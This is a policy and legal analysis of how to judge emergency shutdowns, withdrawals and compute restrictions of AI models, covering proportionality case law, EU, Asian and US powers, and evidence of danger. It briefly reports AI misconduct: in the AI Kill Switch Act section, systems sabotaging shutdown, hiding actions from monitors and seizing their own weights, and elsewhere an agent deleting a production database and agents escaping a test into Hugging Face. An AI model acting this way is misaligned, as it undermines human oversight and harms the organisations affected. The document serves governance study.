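# Judging the proportionality of emergency interventions against dangerous AI systems

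## The measures in question and the test applied to them

When an AI system that many people use appears dangerous, an official or a company executive may have only hours to decide whether to stop it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company withdrew both models from every user within hours and restored access on 1 July.

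An emergency intervention is a measure that a government or company takes at short notice, before a full inquiry, to stop or limit an AI system it thinks dangerous. It may prevent serious harm, but it may also harm people who rely on the system and had no part in the danger. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use an established proportionality test to judge state measures that restrict some people in order to protect others. Under this test, a measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving that aim, and do harm that does not outweigh its benefits.

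### What can be stopped, and by whom

The developer can take a model out of service, which is called a full withdrawal if it applies to every user. A provider can instead leave the model running and cut people off from it, usually by ending their API access, which is use of the model over the internet through the provider's interface. A compute restriction limits or cuts off the chips, cloud service or electricity that the system needs.

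All of these measures have mild and drastic versions. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji contrast blocking one internet address with cutting the links between many, and disconnecting one chip with disconnecting an entire data centre. They warn that broader actions may cause more disruption.

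| Measure | Narrow form | Broad form | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | Switching off one function, or sending risky requests to a weaker model | Full withdrawal | The developer |
| Cutting access | Closing one account or blocking one internet address | Ending API access for all customers | The developer, a cloud company that offers the model, a network operator |
| Compute restriction | Disconnecting one chip | Cutting power to a data centre | The cloud company, the data-centre operator, the electricity supplier |

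A government rarely controls any of this equipment itself. It orders a firm to act, so the result depends on what the firm can technically do. In June 2026, for example, an order about foreign nationals led to a withdrawal for everyone, including Americans.

The firm that receives the order may also control only part of the system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that this is normal for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and program code. The developer, the business that deploys the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of it. Even a clean halt leaves behind tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent.

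How much this matters depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues compare a malicious customer of a commercial model with an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge. Blocking an account or an address may be enough against the customer, but stopping the agent may take several broad measures at once and the cooperation of several firms.

The measures available also depend on where the model's weights are. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when a developer serves a model over an API, the weights never leave the developer's servers. The provider can change, withdraw and restore a hosted model like this, as happened with Fable 5.

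An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, and no one can recall the copies. The developer can stop distributing it, hosting companies can delete their copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but people with copies and their own hardware can keep running it. The same order therefore gives less protection against an open-weight model than against a hosted one, and the developer has full control only until publication.

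### The four questions

According to the human-rights organisation REDRESS (2025), a court asks, in order, whether the state had a proper goal, whether its action bears any logical relation to that goal, whether it could have achieved the goal with less harm, and whether the public gains more than the affected person loses.

A dispute about farm animals shows how to apply the questions. In March 1988 the Council of the European Communities banned the use of certain hormones in livestock. Manufacturers and others challenged the ban in the English High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The 1990 ruling, *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others*, is known as Fedesa.

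*Aim.* The Council wanted to remove the trade distortions caused by member states' different rules on the hormones, and to answer consumers' worries about their health. An aim has to be more than a restatement of the measure. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Canadian version of the test, adds that courts distrust aims that are abstract or idealised. In the case of AI, "withdrawing the model" only restates the measure, and "AI safety" is too vague to test a measure against. An acceptable aim would be "preventing attackers from using this model to break into banks".

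*Suitability.* A measure is suitable if it can contribute to its aim. The challengers said that the hormone ban could not, because the natural hormones in all meat would defeat any test for the forbidden ones, and because a ban would create a dangerous black market. The Court replied that inspectors had other methods of control, which an earlier directive already required, and that allowing only the "natural" hormones would not obviously prevent a black market either. The suitability requirement is easy to meet. In Canada, the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further the goal.

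A measure fails the *necessity* test if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim as well. The challengers proposed information and advice for consumers. This might have calmed shoppers, but the Court accepted the Council's view that, given the needs of health protection, it would not remove the barriers to trade. The answer depended on how the Council had defined its aim, so the first question deserves care even when it looks like a formality. Canadian courts have held that the less restrictive alternative need not match the chosen measure exactly, as long as it would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner".

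The last step is *balancing*, also called proportionality in the strict sense, which weighs the expected benefit against the harm. The traders stood to lose a great deal of money, but the Court held in a single sentence that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for certain traders. It did not use any of the formulas that exist for this kind of weighing.

A measure that fails any one of the questions fails the test. The order still matters, because the first three questions test the measure against its purpose, and only the final one, balancing, takes full account of how badly it hurts people. A measure rarely fails only at balancing, however. The Department of Justice Canada knows of only one case in which the Supreme Court of Canada found that a measure had a legitimate aim and was suitable and necessary, but still rejected it at the balancing stage.

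Fedesa clearly illustrates the questions but is a poor guide to how strictly a court will apply them. The Council had wide discretion in farm policy, so the judges asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". They declined to examine the evidence that the five hormones were safe. The Court considered disagreement among national authorities about the danger enough to let the Council choose a ban.

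### From German police law to Canada and Britain

The proportionality test began in German administrative law, particularly the law of policing, where the jurist Fritz Fleiner summed it up in the maxim that the police should not shoot sparrows with cannons. In *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, Reed (2026), the President of the UK Supreme Court, traces the test into the case law of the EU's court in Luxembourg and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. By the time of *Fedesa*, the Luxembourg judges could call proportionality one of the general principles of Community law.

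The EU later wrote the proportionality test into Article 52(1) of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU's rights agency (FRA) reproduces in *Article 52*. The law must provide for any limit on a Charter right, and the limit must respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve a recognised public interest or the rights of other people.

Canada's Charter of 1982 permits "reasonable limits" on rights that the state can justify in a free and democratic society, and in *R. v. Oakes* (1986) the Supreme Court set out a test for those limits much like the European one. The burden of proof falls on whoever defends the measure, generally the government, which must justify it on the balance of probabilities with cogent evidence. If the science is inconclusive, reason and logic may be enough. Since 2012 the court has preferred an approach drawn from administrative law when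 it reviews an official's individual decision rather than a statute, and an urgent order against one company would normally be an individual decision.

Lord Diplock suggested the proportionality test in the 1980s, but British courts formally adopted it only in 2001, in *Ex parte Daly*, after the Human Rights Act had brought the European Convention on Human Rights into domestic law. The current wording comes from *Bank Mellat* (2013), and the Supreme Court confirmed it in a 2025 ruling on sanctions. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) states the necessity question as whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without compromising the aim.

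So courts everywhere ask nearly the same questions, but they place different burdens on the government. If experts are evenly split on whether a model is dangerous, a court that looks only for manifest error, as in Fedesa, will probably let a ban stand, while a court that makes the government prove its case may strike it down. Anyone who borrows the test also has to decide which of these approaches to take.

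### What American law has instead

The United States has no general proportionality test. The Department of Justice Canada notes that the US Bill of Rights has no clause like Canada's setting out when the state may limit a right. Several narrower US doctrines address some of the same questions.

When a government measure burdens certain fundamental rights, including much of free speech, American courts may require it to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest. Narrow tailoring is close to necessity, because a measure that restricts far more than the danger requires will fail. This test helps a developer or user only if the court first accepts that cutting off a model burdens such a right.

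Courts can also review most agency decisions for arbitrary action under the Administrative Procedure Act. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, and a district court blocked the order. Perez recounts that the judge objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. A European judge could have said much the same under the necessity test. The challengers gained little, though, because the department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction covered only the order it named.

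The closest American counterpart to balancing is the test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds a situation in place until trial. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the effect of Navy sonar on whales, the party that wants the order must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The test can apply to an agency that asks a court to stop an AI system or to a company that asks a court to lift a stop.

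Unlike the proportionality test, none of these doctrines by itself requires an American official to go through all four questions before acting. Rozenshtein called the June 2026 order a "standardless export letter" and argued that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply both standards and a process.

### Two errors, and little time to avoid them

A decision-maker can err by stopping a safe AI system or by failing to stop a dangerous one. Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can also hurt people, because an abrupt stop may make riders fall. Washington's transit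 authority once avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared pranks, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

The Washington case shows that an authority that makes stopping easier will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and vice versa. Only better evidence reduces both errors together, and it takes time to gather.

It is hard to say which error is more common with AI. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept involved no stop. But these incidents come from a database of harms, which will contain many cases in which nobody stopped a dangerous system and few in which somebody needlessly stopped a safe one. In some of the incidents, nobody had the technical means to intervene.

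People mostly invoke the proportionality test against something the state has done, so it is more likely to expose excess than neglect, although Reed's definition covers a public authority's omissions as well as its acts. A decision-maker who wants to guard against both errors should apply the test to inaction too, and ask what harm leaving the system running would do, and to whom.

Much of what the test relies on is missing in an emergency. When the European Community adopted the ban that the Court upheld, it had been legislating on hormones in livestock since 1981. An official who must decide within an afternoon may have one demonstration of a fault, no agreed measure of its severity and no chance to try the milder remedy first. Acting on so little evidence is not always wrong. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash,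 before anyone had established the cause, and China and the European regulator had acted even sooner. But a statute gave the agency the power to do so, and a crash is far stronger evidence than a laboratory finding.

Secrecy makes necessity harder to judge. The order of June 2026 has never been published, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A company that does not know exactly what the government fears cannot easily propose a narrower remedy, though it is the party best able to say whether one would be enough. Judges might not make up for this. Reed notes that the Strasbourg court defers to national authorities much more on national security than on, for example, limits to political debate. Outside scrutiny is therefore likely to be weakest when the evidence is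 hardest to see, so more depends on how honestly the official applied the test at the time.

The proportionality test does not usually bind private companies, such as a developer that withdraws its own model or a cloud company that cuts off a customer, though their contracts and other laws may restrict them. Reed describes proportionality as a standard for the acts of public authorities, and legalblog.ie's *Scope of Charter* explains that the EU Charter applies to EU bodies and to member states when they implement EU law.

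A developer can still use the test, and engineers already have guidance that covers part of it. Feldgoise and colleagues advise anyone who issues a shutdown order to ask which is the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident, and how to verify that it has worked. The first question corresponds to necessity and the second to suitability. Their list leaves out balancing, the question of whether halting the incident is worth the effect on everyone else who uses the system. A developer has to add that question itself. Because it earns money while the model runs, outsiders will want to see why it decided to leave the model on, so it has a reason to put its answer in writing.

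## Finding the legal power and the standard it sets

A government needs a statute to order the withdrawal of an AI model, although a company can withdraw its own model without one. A judge reviewing the order will first ask which law permits it, and the answer affects every later step of the proportionality test. The law's purpose limits the aims an official may pursue. The June 2026 order, for example, used export-control law, which concerns what foreigners may obtain and is an awkward basis for addressing concerns about domestic users. The law also sets out what the official must establish before acting. If it allows only a drastic measure, the official may have no lawful way to choose a milder one.

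Few laws deal directly with stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, from statutes and treaties to technical standards and developers' own safety policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean statutes, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez counted an instrument if it empowers a public authority to order a halt, obliges a firm to halt, or requires developers to build in the ability to halt.

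Even among these seven, Perez found provisions for stopping a running system only in the EU act, the older Korean statute and Vietnam's law. The Californian act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

No legal instrument in force provides for halting an AI system at its servers, chips or power supply, so a government that wants to restrict compute must find its authority in more general law. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, and for some systems an official should check those laws first. Texas, for instance, requires its vehicle department to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not safe to operate.

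### The European Union's power over models

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their own products. A system is the finished application. The European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office and has been able to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026.

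The power to stop a model comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The word "request" understates this power because, as Perez points out, a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

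*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes Article 93 as normally the last stage of an escalation. The AI Office first demands documents under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model under Article 92 through an API or the source code.

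The drafting does not quite match this sequence. The Commission may demand risk mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". No such condition applies to withdrawal or recall, which are far more drastic. Read literally, the text requires more evidence for demanding a new safeguard than for taking the model off the market. A court would probably resist that reading, because proportionality binds the Commission as a general principle of EU law. The Commission would struggle to show that a recall was "necessary" if it had never examined the risk that a safeguard might have removed. An official who plans a withdrawal should therefore have an evaluation, or a good reason not to wait for one.

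The words "necessary" and "appropriate" in Article 93 correspond to the necessity and suitability tests. The article does not mention balancing, which comes from the general principle of proportionality and from Article 52 of the Charter.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that has offered adequate commitments therefore has a good argument that a recall is unnecessary.

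Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

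This is the EU's nearest equivalent to an emergency power over models, but it applies only when a provider appears to have broken the law. It may not cover a provider that has done everything the Act requires, even if its model proves dangerous. The gap may be narrow in practice, because providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and failing to address a serious danger will often look like a breach.

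A provider might also dispute whether the Commission could give itself this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act on arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The provider could argue that a power to ban a model needs a firmer basis in the Act itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows withdrawal and that the regulation only sets out how it may act urgently.

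Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. An authority must state the exact grounds of its decision, tell the provider what remedies it has, and normally give it at least ten working days to be heard beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The 2026 regulation adds fuller rights, but only in proceedings that may end in a fine. In those proceedings, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the file only after receiving them. A provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

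In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Staffing may also limit the Commission. In May 2026 Christoph called the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small and cited a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission has since set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

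### The European Union's power over systems

When the danger lies in one product and not in the underlying model, national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules, can act under Article 79. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within no more than 15 working days. If the operator fails, the authority must itself provisionally restrict, withdraw or recall the system. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use.

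Under Article 81, if the Commission finds a disputed national measure justified, every member state in the Union must restrict the system. If it finds the measure unjustified, the state concerned must withdraw it. The decision against the operator is therefore reviewed a second time, but the review is not fast.

Unlike the interim power over models, the rules on systems also cover a product that complies with the law but is still dangerous. Under Article 82, the authority must require the operator of such a high-risk system (one in a sensitive use such as hiring or medical devices) to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. Article 83 deals with missing paperwork, such as an absent safety marking. It is the only one of these provisions that uses the word "proportionate", but the difference in wording matters little because the general principle of proportionality applies to all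 of them.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending regulation, changed when some of these rules apply and who enforces them. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to GRC Report. Until then, providers do not have to build in the stop button that Article 14 requires, and deployers have no duty under Article 26 to suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk.

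The Omnibus also moved oversight of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Christoph, writing when this was still a proposal, explains that the office has exclusive authority when the same company develops both the model and the system built on it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the change to 2 August 2026. Concerns about a leading developer's own chatbot therefore belong with the AI Office rather than the national regulator.

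### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct provision. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. The agency can act before an incident occurs and judges the danger itself, whereas most of the laws Perez examined are triggered by a breach of the rules or the company's own view of the risk.

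The Korean power has several weaknesses. It allows nothing milder than a shutdown, so any argument about proportionality has to rest entirely on the words "necessary" and "good cause". A hospital whose patients depend on the system would presumably have good cause to refuse. Any agency head can request a shutdown, but none has the lead, and Perez doubts that such a power could meet an emergency. The science minister can recommend that firms prepare for a shutdown but cannot require it.

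Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement an emergency shutdown, which suggests that the means are not yet in place. The act also contains a slower power, under which the science minister may, after an investigation, order an operator to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties.

Vietnam's AI law has applied since March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. The competent state agency may also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail in its duties. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the agency can also demand suspension if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. That power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in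 healthcare, education and finance.

In China, regulators generally have to try milder steps before stopping a service. Under the 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI services, they begin with warnings, public criticism or orders to correct a fault. They order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct the fault or if the circumstances are serious. The milder steps help ensure that a stop order is necessary in ordinary cases, and the exception for serious circumstances lets regulators skip them in an emergency. Providers must themselves limit functions or stop the service if they discover a major security threat.

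### No dedicated power in Britain or the United States

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The full headline adds "created in the US", which points to the practical objection that a British order would have limited effect on a model that a foreign company runs on foreign servers.

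The United States has no dedicated power in force either. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before the June 2026 order. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under that framework, and it gives no one the power to halt a model after release. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

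Later agreements did not fill the gap. On 29 September 2026 the President and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not provide for halting a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The state office that receives such a report gains no power to stop the model. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled.

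### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest thing the United States has to a legal power to stop an AI system is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

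The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

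The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
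- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the incident involving deaths or economic damage has a minimum level of harm, so a model that hides a trivial action from its monitor would qualify. One of Lieu's own examples might also qualify, if the AI agent involved ran on a covered system. In April 2026, that agent deleted a software company's production database while trying to fix a mismatched credential.

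In other respects the trigger is narrow. The incident must already have happened, so a credible warning of an attack next week would not be enough. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) probably would not be enough either if nobody had yet used it to cause harm. The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which are controlled attempts to find a system's faults. Days before the bill, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the definition may exclude this breach, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

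Once there is a covered incident, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This wording ties the response to how serious and urgent the danger is, but does not mention the people who would lose the service. An order could fit the incident and still do more harm than good, and the text would not require the Secretary to consider that.

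The bill deals with side effects elsewhere. When writing the general rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as a graduated framework that includes slowing the model down, switching off one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill does not make these considerations conditions of an emergency order. In the opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes the bill as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". That would be a good statement of necessity, but the bill has no such sentence, so a court would have to find the requirement in the word "proportionate".

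A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition is denied. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill gives users no right to petition, although they may bear most of the harm. The order has no expiry date, and Perez notes that the bill sets no conditions for resuming service.

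Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that believes an order is unlawful would therefore have good reason to obey first and challenge it afterwards. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a mandatory report could reach the Secretary two weeks after the company learned of an emergency, too late for a timely response.

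### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Measures | Wording on proportionality | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (models) | None stated for withdrawal; serious concern after an evaluation for mitigation | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal, recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU General Court |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) (models) | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | None in the article | Hearing, afterwards if urgent; EU General Court |
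| EU AI Act, Article 79 (systems) | A risk and a breach of the Act | Correction, withdrawal, recall | "Appropriate" | Commission review under Article 81; courts |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown | "If necessary"; refusal for good cause | General law |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | Serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall, reassessment | "When necessary" | General law |
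| China, 2026 measures, Article 30 | Violation that is serious or that the provider refuses to correct | Order to stop the service, usually after milder steps | Escalating steps | General law |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (bill only) | One of four kinds of incident that has already occurred | From suspending one account to shutdown | "Proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident | Petition in 48 hours; D.C. Circuit in 60 days |

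None of these provisions expressly requires balancing. A European court would require it under the general principle of proportionality, but an American court reviewing an order under the bill would have to decide whether the word "proportionate" implies it.

### Whether governments need a dedicated power

Supporters of a dedicated power cite the export-control order of June 2026. Lieu calls it "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complains that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill's sponsors want to settle the procedure before the next emergency. Lieu compares the power with the recall of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports having an authority that can act. But recall agencies can usually check a product against an established standard for contamination or a safety defect, and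 no agreed standard exists yet for a dangerous model.

Perez's study of AI incidents found 632 cases in which nobody stopped the system because the means or the authority was missing. Perez classed 506 of these (80 per cent) as legal gaps, meaning that the technology to stop the system existed but no one had the authority to require its use. The legal share would fall to 68 per cent if deepfakes and similar content, which Perez coded as a legal problem, were counted as technical gaps.

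Autonomous systems show the opposite pattern. In the 35 incidents of this kind involving them, the gap was technical in 30 and legal in only 5. A power to issue orders would be least effective against the runaway agents that most worry the bill's sponsors, because the recipient might be unable to carry them out. For those systems, the duty to maintain a working shutdown capability matters more than the emergency power.

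Perez would go further than the bill and let the supervising agency give orders to cloud companies, firms that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could act where necessary to avert serious, imminent harm, without waiting for an incident to run its course. Its orders would have to identify the activity to be stopped and limit disruption to other users. This wording would protect third parties better than the bill's, but the power would reach many more companies.

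Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does clearly assign the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee who would not need a judge's approval in advance. Concentrating the power makes a fast decision possible, but it also gives one official strong leverage over companies that the government may have other reasons to pressure. Spreading it among many agencies, as Korea does, reduces that danger but creates confusion about who should act.

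It is less clear what the order would shut off, because it binds the company that operates the system, and that company may control only one part of an agent. The revenue threshold also excludes a dangerous open-weight model whose developer earns little from it. Perez warns that an attacker who can impersonate the authority could use the shutdown mechanism to take over the system or switch it off, so firms would have to verify every command.

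The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because of the flaws in its trigger.

These are good reasons to write the law carefully but weaker reasons to have no law, because governments already stop models without one. Later in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Perez notes that the company complied under protest and that the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. A company that complies with a request has no order to appeal and no statutory standard to hold the government to. Opponents can fairly reply that making it easier to stop models leads to more false alarms.

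The conditions attached to the power therefore matter a great deal, and some of the bill's gaps would be easy to close. The duty to consider disruption of critical infrastructure now applies only to rulemaking, and Congress could extend it to each emergency order. Congress could also add Lieu's promise that a shutdown will be used only when no lesser measure would be enough.

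## Establishing the danger: what evidence is enough to act

A law may allow an official to act on an "imminent harm" or an "urgent risk", but it rarely specifies what evidence would show one. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" when someone discovers a new jailbreak. An official with a worrying report and only a few hours has to work out exactly what the alleged danger is and how much proof the planned measure requires.

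### Turning "dangerous" into a testable claim

The statement "this model is dangerous" is too vague for any test to refute. A testable claim specifies what harm the model could cause, to whom, by what route, how soon, how likely it is, and how much worse things would be than without the model.

Suppose a security researcher tells a government agency that an unusual prompt makes a hosted model write working attack code for remote-access software that many hospitals use. The agency could restate the report as a claim that within a month, criminals who could not write such code themselves may use the model to break into hospitals and lock patient records, and that no other available tool would let them do it. Different people can then check different parts of this claim. A tester can run the code against a copy of the software. The software's maker should know how many hospitals have the vulnerable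 version and when a fix will be ready. The police may know whether criminals already have the prompt.

The likelihood of harm is the hardest part to estimate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compares two ways of setting thresholds for biological risks. A developer can describe a specific scenario, such as AI helping a non-expert create a bioweapon, and assess how much its model would contribute. Or it can set a numerical limit on risk, based on the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm. The Forum considers numerical limits difficult to use reliably because future risks are so hard to estimate. Scenarios have a clearer link to real harm, but realistic ones are hard to write. In an emergency, an official can probably do no better than one well-defined scenario with a rough range for its likelihood.

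Developers already set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a model that reaches a threshold needs more scrutiny or additional safeguards, so crossing one does not prove that the developer must withdraw the model. It is much more worrying if a model has crossed a threshold and the developer has not added the safeguards. The frameworks may also be too vague to settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

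### Capability gain

The most important part of the claim that a model is dangerous is the comparison with a world without it. The model's capability gain is what it adds to what people can already do with other available tools. Stopping the model can prevent only the harm that depends on this gain. If criminals can get the same attack code from another public model, stopping this one hinders them little, but it also deprives hospital security staff who use it for defence.

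One simple check is to run the same task on other available models. Anthropic did this with the report behind the June order and found that weaker models could produce the same results. An agency can repeat the check on any public model within hours, without the developer's help.

The check is also easy to do badly. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test, HonestCyberEval, that shows the model the code containing the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. Similarly, a weaker model that finds a flaw after testers tell it where to look has not matched a model that found the flaw unaided in a large program. Testers should give every model the same information and record how many attempts it needed and how many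 of its answers were wrong.

The result also depends on the attacker's skill, since a model may help an amateur enormously and an expert not at all. For biological weapons, the Forum sees developers converging on a threshold of help to non-experts. Anthropic's rating for cyber jailbreaks reserves its top score for output that matches a domain expert's work or significantly speeds up experts. The most direct measurement is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Such trials are slow, and even careful developers skip them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic the best score in every domain but noted that the company's latest round of risk assessment had not included such a trial.

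Capability gain changes over time even if the model does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a model that could have found it then, when no other tool could, would have had a large capability gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so finding it gives a model no capability gain.

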